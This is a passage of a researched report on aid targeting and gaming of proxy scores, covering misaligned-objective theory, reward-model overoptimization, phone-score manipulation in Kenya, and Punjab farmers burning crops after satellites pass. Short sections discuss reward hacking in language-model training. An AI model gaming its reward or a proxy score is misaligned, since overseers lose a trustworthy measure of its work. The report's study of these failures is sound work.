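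Haushofer and colleagues weighed need against benefit using a welfare function in which extra consumption counts for less as a person gets richer. They then chose the half of households whose payments would add most to total welfare. Even with the strongest preference for the poor they tried, the share of chosen households outside the most deprived half was 64% when the outcome was consumption, 49% when it was assets and 41% when it was income. The journal version, *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (2025), concludes that choosing by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

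Food was a partial exception. The most deprived gained as much as the group that gained most on an index of problems such as skipped meals, but only about half as much on total household food consumption.

These results come from families who all had thatched roofs, received a single large payment, and were followed for less than three years. They do not show that a monthly payment meant to prevent hunger should go to better-off families. Haushofer and colleagues also warn that paying those who gain most could deepen inequality, because widows and households with few working-age adults tended to gain less. These groups may need larger or longer support, or a different kind of help.

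### What ranking by a prediction costs

Any algorithm that picks the places with the most extreme predictions will pick some of them because of prediction errors. If the predictions are calibrated, meaning that places with a given predicted wealth have that wealth on average, the harm from these errors is limited and easy to calculate.

Suppose true wealth and calibrated predictions of it both follow bell curves, and the predictions have an R² of 0.75. The poorest tenth of places average 1.76 standard deviations below mean wealth. The predictions vary only √0.75, or about 0.87, times as much as true wealth, so the lowest tenth of predictions average 1.52 of the same standard deviations below the mean. Because the predictions are calibrated, the true wealth of the places chosen also averages 1.52 below. The agency therefore reaches places that are about 13% closer to the mean than those it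 would choose with perfect knowledge. This percentage stays the same if the agency chooses the lowest hundredth instead, so a stricter choice still finds poorer places.

Uncalibrated predictions can be much more misleading. When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary regression to choose which households to pay, it predicted more than twice the gain those households actually had. Their preferred method, a version of the random forest built to limit such errors, predicted smaller gains, but the households it chose gained more.

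A score can also look good in ordinary cases and fail at the top. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three options:

| Option | How often it occurs | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the options correctly in 98% of cases, but an algorithm that searches for the highest score picks C, the worst option. This failure is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same danger in AI training, where strong optimization leads to cases that were rare in the training data.

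### Why choosing actions is riskier than ranking

A calibrated map shows the average wealth of places that look a certain way, but not how wealthy a place would become if someone made it look that way.

When an agency only ranks places, the errors already exist before it chooses, and their spread limits the damage. But an agency that chooses projects by their effect on the score can create more error by spending more. In the invented example of food and roofs, the score overstated the benefit of the roofs by $850 per household. For 1,000 households that comes to $850,000, and nothing in the score limits the total. If a project also took away something the images don't show, welfare could fall while the score kept rising.

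#### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied when this harm is certain. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, but the objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. They proved that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level there. Otherwise the optimizer could still take resources from an omitted attribute to raise one that the objective includes.

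The original example is a system that recommends online content, but the same arithmetic applies to a village. In the village version, welfare is the sum of housing, roads, food and health, none of which can fall below zero. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, so each additional unit of any one of them uses more of the budget than the last. The planner's score includes only housing and roads.

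| Stage | Housing | Roads | Food | Health | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The village benefits at first, so an early evaluation would support the project. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the eventual loss can be arbitrarily large if changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state, and if some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

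Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the result is too weak because an omitted attribute may not be able to fall very far. In one of Neth's examples, two attributes both start at 2, for a total of 4. Maximizing one drives the other to zero but raises the total to about 4.25. If both start at 3, the same optimization lowers the total from 6 to about 4.25. Neth also finds the condition too strong because it excludes any measure of welfare with a worst possible level, even though optimization can obviously do harm under such measures.

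Neth proposes a condition that avoids both problems. Some attribute omitted from the score must be above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum must be worse than today's. When this condition holds, fully optimizing the score leaves people worse off than doing nothing. A village would meet the condition if no amount of roofing could make up for losing its clinic.

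Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the omitted attributes constant, or repeatedly changing the objective so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. Neth points out that both are hard if the omitted attributes can't be measured, which is usually why an objective leaves them out. For public policy, Neth suggests optimizing the score, checking whether people's lives are getting better or worse, and stopping if they are getting worse. This requires less information, and a donor could make the check by regularly asking a small random sample of households what they eat and whether they can get medical care.

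#### How hard to optimize a learned score

AI developers face the same problem when they train language models. They often fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. In earlier experiments, the true quality of the answers rose with more optimization and then levelled off or fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how far the training data can support such optimization. They prove that the true gain cannot exceed

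σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality across answers, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. K measures how far the optimized choices depart from the original ones.

In the earlier example of villages, choosing at random from the poorest tenth instead of from all villages has a K of log 10, or 2.3. The limit is then 2.15 standard deviations, while choosing with perfect knowledge achieves 1.76.

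Once K exceeds the logarithm of the amount of data, more optimization can't raise the limit and may do harm. More data raises the limit only slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by about 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a large AI model replaced human judges, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. The predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true gains. The theory assumes normally distributed quality and training on comparisons, so it doesn't give a safe level of optimization for a wealth map trained on surveys.

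*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a very capable optimizer does worse than one that ignores the score, unless the score carries an enormous amount of information about what people value. An optimizer with limited abilities can still improve on the present. By that reasoning, an aid algorithm that can only decide which villages get a fixed payment is safer than one that can design any kind of project, even if both use the same map.

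## Kenya: an experiment in which people gamed a phone-based score

Algorithms that divide an aid budget usually assume that people will not change their traits to get a larger payment. Researchers in Kenya tested this assumption by offering smartphone users money if their phone use, tracked by an app, looked like that of high earners. Telling participants how the app scored them raised the error of standard scoring rules by 23%. Rules designed to withstand gaming cut that increase to 9.3%.

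### A rule that changes its own data

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, start from a rule that multiplies each of a person's behaviors by a weight and adds up the results:

score = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ might be the number of texts a person sends in a week, β₁ is its weight and α is a constant. The person receives a payment equal to the score, so each additional text adds β₁ to it. The policymaker wants the score to be as close as possible to y, the payment the person should get.

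Everyone has a natural level of each behavior, which they would choose if nobody were scoring them. Moving away from it takes time, money or trouble. The model assumes that this cost rises with the square of the change, so changing behavior k by an amount d costs ½cₖd². A person keeps going until one more unit costs as much as it earns. That happens when cₖd = βₖ, or

d = βₖ / cₖ

Once the rule is in use, its input data therefore depend on the rule itself. People change a behavior more when the rule gives it more weight, and the behaviors that are easiest to change shift the most.

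If everyone gamed the score equally well, all scores would rise by the same amount. The policymaker could subtract that amount from α and the score would lose no accuracy, although people would still have wasted their effort. The score becomes less accurate when some people can game it more easily than others, because a high score may then reflect either high earnings or spare time and access to cheap texts.

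A standard regression chooses the weights that minimize the average of

(y − α − Σ βₖxₖ)²

where xₖ is the natural level of behavior k. The strategy-robust estimator uses the level that the person would choose under the rule instead:

(y − α − Σ βₖ(xₖ + βₖ/cₖ))²

Each weight now appears twice, because it determines both how much a behavior counts toward the score and how much people change that behavior. The policymaker doesn't know how hard it is for any individual to change their behavior, but has an estimate of how this difficulty varies between people. The computer averages over random draws from that estimate.

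#### An example with texts and calls

Suppose the right payment is 1.4 points for texts plus 1 point for calls, both measured in standard deviations from the average. Texts and calls have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the people never game the score. For the other half, c is 0.5 for texts and 5 for calls.

A standard regression gives texts a weight of 1.4 and calls a weight of 1, and it fits the training data without error. Once the rule is in use, each gamer raises their texts by 1.4/0.5, or 2.8, and their calls by 1/5, or 0.2. This adds 1.4 × 2.8 + 1 × 0.2, or 4.12 points, to the score of each gamer, and gamers are half the population.

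| Rule | Weight on texts | Weight on calls | Average squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression | 1.40 | 1.00 | 8.5 |
| Standard regression without texts | 0 | 1.70 | 1.6 |
| Strategy-robust | 0.61 | 1.26 | 0.8 |

The strategy-robust rule cuts the weight on texts by more than half and raises the weight on calls, which can partly replace texts because the two are correlated. It also performs better than a rule that ignores texts, because texts still carry some information. Björkegren and colleagues found the same in simulations based on their Kenyan data, where excluding the most easily changed behaviors sometimes removed useful ones.

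The estimator doesn't always reduce the weight on behaviors that people can fake. It can increase the weight if the people who game most easily are also the ones who should be paid, because gaming then helps identify them.

### What people changed, and at what price

The experiment ran from 2019 to January 2020 with 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Nairobi. They installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location, but not the content of messages. Every Wednesday the app offered each person a new way to earn money.

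In the first phase, the researchers measured how hard it was for people to change each behavior. In some weeks people got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behavior. In others they got a randomly chosen amount for a single behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call. The table converts the resulting estimates into how much more of each activity a typical participant would do per week if paid one cent per action.

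| Behavior | Additional actions per week |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 0.2 |

Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing texts and calls were easier to change than incoming ones. Complex features, such as how much a person's call lengths varied, were harder to change than simple counts. Average call length hardly changed. A feature can be informative and still easy to fake. For example, average battery level was among the better predictors of income or intelligence, but a person can raise it by charging the phone more often.

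People also differed in their ability to game the score. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier than the rest. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

### Paying people to look like high earners

In the second phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, or about $10, "if the app guesses you are a high-income earner". Other offers rewarded people for seeming intelligent, married or sociable. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a standard or a strategy-robust rule. They told some participants only what the app was guessing, and showed others the weights and a calculator to work out their earnings. Every rule used at most three behaviors so it would fit on a small screen.

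The standard rule for income deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, and added 0.07 cents for each text received and 0.63 cents for each call made. The robust rule deducted only 0.11 cents for each text sent and slightly reduced the weight on calls, to 0.54 cents. It also replaced texts received with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

Across all the traits the app tried to guess, the typical gap between what people were paid and what they should have been paid was as follows.

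| | Standard rules | Strategy-robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the error of the standard rules by 23%. The 9.3% figure compares disclosed robust rules with secret standard ones, so it reflects changes in both secrecy and method. Disclosed robust rules had 11% more error than secret robust rules. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier draft by the same researchers, estimated the loss from disclosure at about 8%.

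Among disclosed rules, the robust ones had an 11% smaller error than the standard ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

The 23% figure probably overstates the damage from disclosing a typical rule. The researchers chose the traits partly because the standard and robust rules differed on them, according to the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. That choice favours traits whose rules are easy to game. Some traits also described phone use itself, such as the number of texts a person had sent in the first week.

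The rules for predicting income and intelligence were inaccurate. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so even without gaming, the income rule was only about 1% more accurate than paying everyone the same amount. The researchers attribute this to a small sample of similar people, each observed for a short time. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about gaming than about whether phone records can be used to identify poor people.

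The model of gaming was also only partly right. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard rules, far above the actual $4.64, but its prediction of $4.02 for the robust rules was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, not by predicting exactly how much people will game.

If so, rough cost estimates may be enough. The researchers asked 171 people, most of them online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviors. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a rule for income based on these guesses still achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement. For intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement.

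#### From digital credit to aid

The app imitated digital credit, in which lenders decide whom to lend to by analysing how applicants use their phones. More than a quarter of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan in 2018. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid rewards instead. The experiment did not allocate aid, and nobody lost a payment because someone else had gamed the score.

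An aid applicant would want to look poor, which could mean making fewer calls instead of more. Participants in Kenya seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards, although the researchers tested few penalties. People may also be reluctant to give up calls they need for work or family. But aid can be worth much more than $10. The program in Bangladesh paid about $300 per household, which would justify months of effort. So the 23% can't be used to forecast what would happen in a phone-based aid program like Togo's.

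### When repeated retraining settles down

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. The task is to design a rule for people who can change their features in response to it, at a cost. Björkegren and colleagues credit an early treatment to Moritz Hardt and others, who showed in 2016 that finding even a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in general but feasible for certain kinds of cost. Performative prediction is a broader term for predictions that change the data they are meant to predict, whether or not anyone is gaming them. For instance, a forecast that a bank will fail can cause a run on the bank.

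Companies usually respond to gaming by keeping the rule secret and retraining it as behavior changes. A simple case shows when the retrained rule stops changing. The rule uses one behavior, which has a natural variance of 1, and the right payment is b times the behavior's natural level. If the rule gives the behavior a weight of β, each person shifts it by gβ, where g is 1 divided by how difficult the behavior is for that person to change. Across people, g has variance v and is independent of natural behavior.

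1. Gaming adds vβ² to the variance of the behavior, which rises to 1 + vβ².
2. Its covariance with the right payment remains b, because gaming is unrelated to natural behavior.
3. A regression on the new data divides the covariance by the variance, so the new weight is b / (1 + vβ²).

If vb² is less than 4, the weight settles as these steps are repeated. With b and v both at 1, it goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and settles at 0.68. If vb² is more than 4, the weight never settles. With v at 9 and b still at 1, it goes from 1 to 0.1, 0.92 and 0.12, and eventually alternates between about 0.87 and 0.13. A high weight leads people to game until the behavior looks uninformative, so the analyst lowers the weight. People then game less, the behavior looks informative again, and the analyst raises the weight.

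The condition means that retraining settles if, at the weight where it would settle, gaming adds less variance to the behavior than people's natural differences do.

Even after retraining has settled, the resulting rule is less accurate than the strategy-robust one. In the example with v at 1, the average squared error is 0.32 with retraining and 0.29 with the strategy-robust weight of 0.59. Each retraining treats the current amount of gaming as fixed, whereas the robust estimator accounts for how a lower weight would reduce gaming.

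Björkegren and colleagues simulated a more extreme case with three behaviors. After 1,000 rounds of retraining, the average squared error was still swinging between about 8,400 and 1,100, compared with 6.9 for the robust rule. Before every round, the newly trained rule looked accurate on its training data. Training on all past rounds made the swings smaller, but the rule still did worse than the robust one.

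Retraining worked better in simulations based on the costs measured in Kenya. After about four rounds, the retrained rule was nearly as accurate as the robust rule, but then its accuracy fell. When the rule predicted intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining. An aid agency would also have to pay for a new survey each round to get ground truth.

### Hidden televisions, altered scores and avoided jobs

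People also respond to proxy means tests in real programs. Indonesia's government tested this when it collected data on 25 million households to decide who should get aid. In randomly selected provinces, it added questions about flat-screen televisions and phone SIM cards. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) found that households asked the new questions reported fewer televisions than households in the other provinces in a separate survey six months later. The earlier draft by Björkegren and colleagues puts the underreporting at 16%.

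Television sales did not change, so families apparently hid televisions instead of going without them. That fits the model, since denying that you own a television is much easier than giving one up. The effect also faded after the first six months, and the researchers found no change in reported or actual SIM card ownership. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that asking about assets probably does little to distort what people buy.

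In Colombia, the manipulation involved politicians and officials. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that determined eligibility for social benefits, including health insurance. At first, some local politicians timed the household interviews around elections. After the government released the scoring formula to local officials, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at the eligibility threshold.

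The number of households should change gradually from one score to the next, because real poverty doesn't change abruptly at an administrative cut-off. A large group just on the eligible side suggests that someone adjusted scores to make those households eligible. The break at the cut-off was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that some officials were trading benefits for votes. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that the manipulation was worth 7% of the national health and social security budget.

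The strategy-robust estimator assumes that a behavior gets harder to change the further a person moves it. It isn't designed for this kind of fraud, because an official with access to the form can change any answer about as easily as any other. A score computed directly from phone records or satellite images has no interview answers for a local official to alter, although someone with access to the database could still change the score.

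The Indonesian workers who stayed out of formal jobs pose a different problem, because doing so changed their actual welfare. Pritadrajati reports a similar pattern in Uruguay, where formal employment fell under a program that explicitly based eligibility on registered earnings. The cash is probably not the cause, since a review of seven randomized evaluations in six countries found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage adults from working.

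A robust scoring rule would not prevent this harm, because the estimator treats the right payment as fixed. It also gives no weight to the time and money people spend on gaming the score.

### Should the rule be secret?

The Kenyan experiment gives some support for secrecy. When the standard rules were hidden, their error was $3.78, only slightly above the $3.66 expected without gaming. Participants who saw the rule changed their behavior in the rewarded direction in 75% of the researchers' estimates, compared with 39% for those who did not. People who didn't know the rule could still try to game it, but they often guessed wrong. Those who had to guess how a high earner uses a phone tended to send more texts, which lowered their scores.

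Secrecy is unlikely to last in a real program. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who spent several months working out a digital lender's algorithm with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day. Participants in their experiment had little chance to learn a secret rule, because each offer lasted a week and nobody who had seen the rule for a trait later got a secret offer for the same trait. The experiment therefore measured how well secrecy works at first, before people have told each other who was paid.

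Secrecy also makes a phone-based score even harder to appeal. The European Union's data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. The disclosed rules in Kenya were simple enough for a participant to check by hand. Togo's phone model was far more complex, and nobody has measured how much accuracy such a model would lose if it were disclosed. An agency that wanted to disclose its model might have to use a simpler and less accurate one from the start, a loss that the 9.3% doesn't include.

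Secrecy also doesn't reliably stop people from changing how they live. Pritadrajati suggests that an opaque algorithm could discourage gaming but also make families more cautious. In the Kenyan researchers' model, uncertainty about the rule reduces gaming only if people dislike risk, but such people may also turn down a job because it might count against them. The Indonesian evidence points the same way, since fewer recipients entered formal employment even though they may not have known exactly how the ranking worked. If the rule were published, families could at least see which jobs would not affect their aid.

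The effect of disclosure also depends on who learns the rule. In Colombia the government gave the formula to local officials, some of whom had a motive and the means to alter scores. Publishing the formula and the distribution of scores would let outsiders look for a suspicious break at the threshold, as Camacho and Conover did.

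## India: farmers who burn after the satellite has passed

India's official count of crop fires relies on satellites that pass over at known hours, and most large fires in Punjab now occur after those hours. Between 2022 and 2025, the count fell by about 90% in Punjab and Haryana, but by one estimate the burnt area in Punjab fell by only 37%. This case is relevant to poverty maps, even though it doesn't concern welfare, because it documents people adapting to a satellite measure that carries penalties.

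### How the government counts fires

Nearly a million farmers in Punjab grow rice and then wheat on the same land. They have about 25 days between the two crops to clear the rice stubble, according to *Punjab's Stubble-Burning Crisis Persists As Alternatives Are Costly For Small Farmers* (2026). One farmer in the article paid each labourer about 7,000 rupees ($70) to clear it by hand. Burning costs almost nothing, but the smoke spreads across northern India and adds to Delhi's pollution.

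The Indian Agricultural Research Institute counts the fires from 15 September to 30 November each year. According to Deccan Herald, it uses two heat sensors, MODIS and VIIRS, on three NASA satellites that pass over India between 10:30 am and 1:30 pm. The satellites return between 10:30 pm and 1:30 am, according to Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* (2026). A fire that starts at 4 pm and is out by 10 pm is therefore not counted.

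The sensors also miss many midday fires. CEEW, a research organisation in Delhi, notes that the average farm in Punjab covers 4 hectares, while one VIIRS pixel covers 14 and one MODIS pixel covers 100. Several fires in the same pixel count as one. CEEW bought very detailed images of about 74 square kilometres of Punjab for two days in November 2020. The images showed 169 fires, of which VIIRS had recorded seven and MODIS none.

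This undercounting alone does not create a false decline. If a sensor always records 4% of fires, its count still halves when the number of fires halves. But if farmers start burning later in the day, the sensor records a smaller share of the fires, and the count falls even if they burn as much as before.

### Penalties for farmers and pressure on officials

In December 2015 India's environmental court, the National Green Tribunal, banned crop burning in five states. It set fines of 2,500 to 15,000 rupees ($36 to $215), depending on the size of the farm. *Are crop residue burning bans effective?* (Khanna, Mahajan and Ramanujam, 2025) compares fires in these states with fires in seven neighbouring states that had no ban. The ban reduced fires by about 30% of their earlier average, but the effect faded to almost nothing within two to three years.

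Khanna and colleagues suggest that farmers were cautious until they learned that the authorities seldom imposed fines. Even in the state and year with the strictest enforcement, fines averaged 38 rupees, or about 50 cents, per burnt holding. The study's MODIS data end in 2020, before most of the shift in Punjab.

The central government later doubled the fines, to as much as 30,000 rupees, according to the news site LatestLY. Free Press Journal's *Punjab Stubble Burning 2026* (2026) reports that Punjab had imposed 4.04 million rupees in fines and opened 647 police cases by early November 2026. The fines averaged about 1,700 rupees for each of the 2,347 fires recorded by then. That was still far below the cost of a labourer, but a farmer also risked a police case.

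Officials have their own reasons to want a low count. *Punjab logs highest number of stubble burning cases* (Bajwa, 2026) reports that in 2026 the districts with the most recorded fires received show-cause notices, which are formal demands to explain a failure. The Hindustan Times editorial *Correct count of farm fires needed* (2026) argues that the falling count has replaced the scale of burning as the measure of success.

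### What the continuous satellites show

A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator and can photograph the same region every 10 to 30 minutes. Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) used one, the European Meteosat, and found that farm fires peaked at about 1:30 pm in 2020 and 5 pm in 2024, according to The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble-burning time to dodge satellite tracking*. Mehul Pandya, one of the scientists, told Shaastra that burning had also become concentrated in fewer hours.

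From 2020 to 2024, the VIIRS satellite count fell by an average of 18,883 fires a year, while the Meteosat count barely changed, rising by 43 a year.

iFOREST, an Indian environmental organisation, extended the comparison to 2025. It found that more than 90% of Punjab's large fires in 2024 and 2025 occurred after 3 pm, compared with 3% in 2021, The Wire reports. In Haryana most large fires had occurred after 3 pm since 2019. These figures describe large fires because geostationary satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres up, and their coarse images miss small ones.

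Measurements on the ground also point to later burning. A Japanese-led project called Aakash placed 30 low-cost pollution sensors in rural Punjab, Haryana and Delhi. In 2024 the sensors recorded more smoke than the falling satellite count of fires could explain. The researchers' simulation matched their readings much better when they moved the peak of burning from the afternoon to 6:30 pm.

### How far burning really fell

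Burnt fields stay dark after the fire is out, so burnt area is a better measure than fire counts when farmers change the time of day they burn. iFOREST mapped burnt area with Sentinel-2, a pair of satellites that take much sharper images than those used to count fires. The table compares iFOREST's results with the fire counts and with other burnt-area figures that NewsX reports.

| Measure | Area | Period | Change |
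|---|---|---|---|
| Official fire count | Punjab and Haryana | 2022 to 2025 | down about 90% |
| VIIRS fire count | Punjab and Haryana | 2020 to 2024 | down 18,883 a year |
| Meteosat fire count | Punjab and Haryana | 2020 to 2024 | up 43 a year |
| Burnt area, iFOREST | Punjab | 2022 to 2025 | down 37% |
| Burnt area, iFOREST | Haryana | 2019 to 2025 | down 25% |
| Burnt area, NewsX | Punjab | 2022 to 2023 | up 24% |
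| Burnt area, NewsX | Haryana | 2021 to 2023 | up 137% |

Between 2022 and 2025, iFOREST's estimate of burnt area in Punjab fell by 37%, while the official fire count fell by about 90%. The satellites therefore recorded about a sixth as many fires per burnt square kilometre in 2025 as in 2022. If the actual number of fires fell in line with burnt area, roughly two fifths of the reported fall was real.

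The estimate is rough because the burnt-area figures disagree. For Punjab in 2022, iFOREST gives 31,447 square kilometres and NewsX gives 15,400. Sentinel-2 passes only once every five days, so it misses burn marks that disappear sooner, and burnt fields are hard to distinguish from half-burnt ones in satellite images.

Some decline in burning is plausible. Between 2018 and 2025, the central government allotted 37 billion rupees for managing crop residue, and Punjab now has about 160,000 machines for it, according to Business Standard's *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (2026). Kahan Singh Pannu, a former chairman of Punjab's pollution board who now farms, told The Tribune that many farmers had given up burning.

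The official count can also move in the wrong direction. It fell by 53% from 2024 to 2025 in both states. But according to NASA, Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist based there, found more fires in 2025 than in 2024 using a South Korean geostationary satellite. His count for 2025 was still lower than for 2021, 2022 or 2023.

### Why farmers burn later

NASA's account puts most fires between 4 pm and 6 pm and quotes Jethva as saying that "farmers have changed their behavior", but it doesn't give a motive. Other possible reasons for burning in the late afternoon, such as drier straw or the end of the working day, already existed in 2020, so they don't easily explain a shift of three and a half hours in four years. A change in the weather would probably have affected both states at about the same time, but Haryana's farmers shifted years before Punjab's.

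Other explanations account for a lower fire count better than they account for a later peak. For example, according to IndiaSpend's *30% Drop In Punjab Stubble Burning Incidents In 2022* (2022), three cloudy days during that year's main burning period may have hidden fires, and more farmers burned only part of their stubble. Neither would make fires appear at 5 pm instead of 1:30 pm.

In March 2024 the director of Haryana's space applications centre told the Commission for Air Quality Management, the central body responsible for Delhi's air, that many farmers knew when the satellites passed and burned afterwards, according to commission minutes quoted by NewsX. Deliberate evasion is therefore the most likely main cause of the later burning, although the satellite data cannot show how many farmers had that motive. Some may have been avoiding inspectors on the ground.

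Local officials may have helped farmers avoid detection. In 2024, India Today's reporters interviewed farmers, agricultural officers and village land-record officials in Punjab, and reported that government officers had guided farmers to burn after 4 pm (Business Today, *Farm Fires After Dark*, 2024). The interviews do not establish how common this was, but both groups had an incentive, since an unrecorded fire spares the farmer a fine and keeps the official's district off the list of the worst.

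NASA cites modelling research suggesting that smoke from evening fires builds up more overnight, because the lowest layer of the atmosphere is shallower then and has weaker winds. Burning later may therefore have worsened the pollution that the fire count was supposed to help reduce, whereas the Indonesian families who hid their televisions from enumerators made only the data worse.

### The government's response and the 2026 season

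The Supreme Court asked for round-the-clock fire data in November 2024, according to NDTV's *Stubble Burning After 4 pm*. A year later, the central government still reported the 90% fall to parliament. According to The Tribune, Adarshpal Vig, the chairman of Punjab's pollution board, said both satellites and teams on the ground were watching for fires.

Sachin Ghude, who heads the government's forecasting system for Delhi's air, told The Wire that burnt area was a much better measure than fire counts. But burnt-area data arrive a few days late, and his system needs them immediately. He also said that fires give only a weak heat signal in the coarse geostationary images, and that his team was still testing ways to use those images.

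In October 2026 the central government told states to monitor burning after 3 pm, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm* (2026). The air-quality commission had also ordered Punjab to deploy 125 drones and Haryana 50. The drones could have checked the count of recorded fires, but Punjabi Jagran's *Stubble Burning Cases Decline Compared to Previous Years* (2026) reports that Punjab deployed only 66, because so few fires had been recorded, and Haryana deployed 20.

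Punjab recorded 7,206 fires in the 2026 season, 41% more than in 2025 but 90% fewer than in 2021. Haryana's count fell again, from 662 to 362. Punjab's highest daily count, 1,152, came on Diwali, 8 November. Evening burning continued, with India's weather satellite showing a surge in the four days before 1 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Delhi's smog came from farm fires lit after NASA's satellite passed* (2026).

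The 41% rise could have occurred even if farmers didn't burn more. If evening patrols made late burning riskier, some farmers may have gone back to burning at midday, when the satellites could record the fires. It is impossible to tell from the official count whether farmers burned more or only burned earlier in the day.

Daily pollution figures don't settle whether fires are being missed either. Stubble smoke made up about 5% of Delhi's fine-particle pollution on Diwali and 13% on 14 November, when the official count for three states was only 80 fires. Business Standard notes that smoke takes time to reach Delhi and depends on the wind, so a mismatch between smoke and fire counts on one day is weak evidence of hidden fires.

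### What carries over to poverty maps

A farmer can easily wait a few hours to light a fire. Replacing a metal roof with thatch is much harder for a family, so the model of manipulation costs tested in Kenya would predict much less manipulation of this kind. Throwing straw over the roof on the day a satellite passes would be easier, but a model that combines images from many dates, as Pettersson and colleagues' 2026 model does, would still rely mostly on images of the real roof. Switching off lights is also easier than replacing a roof, but if the map uses average brightness over a year, a village would have to stay dark for months.

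A farmer who hides a fire also gets the whole benefit, whereas one family can barely change the average for an area, as with Nigeria's wards. Suppose a village has 200 families, and a model's estimate would rise by 20 points if they all replaced thatch with metal roofs. One family that goes back to thatch lowers the score by 0.1 points. To bring the village from 41 points to below a cut-off of 40, 11 families would have to go back to thatch, and the other 189 would gain just as much without giving up anything.

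An official can change which places the score covers without changing any building. Suppose a ward has four equally populated map squares with scores of 30, 34, 44 and 56. Its average is 41, just above the cut-off. If an official moves the richest square into a neighbouring ward that is already too rich to qualify, the average falls to 36 and the remaining three squares qualify. An official who controls the list of residents could also register outsiders as residents of a chosen ward. Neither trick would show up as an error in the satellite model.

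There is little evidence on whether anyone has gamed a satellite welfare map. The evaluations of Nigeria's and Togo's programs compared the maps' rankings with surveys but did not test whether residents or officials had tried to change a place's score, so they cannot show whether gaming occurred. The documented cases involve other measures: asset questions in Indonesia, a poverty score in Colombia, phone use in Kenya and fire counts in India.

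In India, researchers detected the evasion by comparing the official count with a measure that farmers had not been trying to avoid. An agency that uses a map to allocate payments could make a similar check by surveying a random sample of places on both sides of the cut-off after each round. If the share of places just below the cut-off that were richer than their scores implied had risen, the agency would have reason to look for gaming, though an ageing model could cause the same pattern. The agency could also set the boundaries before publishing any scores and investigate any later boundary changes.

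Burnt area could become a target too. If India began fining farmers based on burn marks, a farmer could plough the marks under before the next Sentinel-2 pass, up to five days later.

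## Kenya: health premiums set by predicted income

Since October 2024, Kenya's government has used a model's prediction of income to set health insurance premiums for people without a salary. Journalists rebuilt the model and found that it overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households. The model uses questionnaire answers rather than satellite images or phone records, but like satellite models, it is trained on a household survey and makes the poor look richer than they are. The journalists' audit is unusually detailed, so it shows what outsiders need in order to check a welfare model and what a household can do about a wrong score.

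### How the government sets a premium

More than 80% of Kenya's workers are in the informal economy and have no payslips. Membership of the National Hospital Insurance Fund was voluntary for them and cost a flat KSh500 (just under $4) a month. The Social Health Authority (SHA) replaced the fund in October 2024, and registration became compulsory.

The new rules appeared in the Kenya Gazette in March 2024 as *The Social Health Insurance Regulations, 2024*. A salaried household pays 2.75% of its gross pay. Any other household pays annually, at 2.75% of the income that a "means testing instrument" estimates for it. The minimum premium is KSh300 a month. The instrument that sets these households' premiums also identifies those too poor to pay, whose premiums the national or county government covers.

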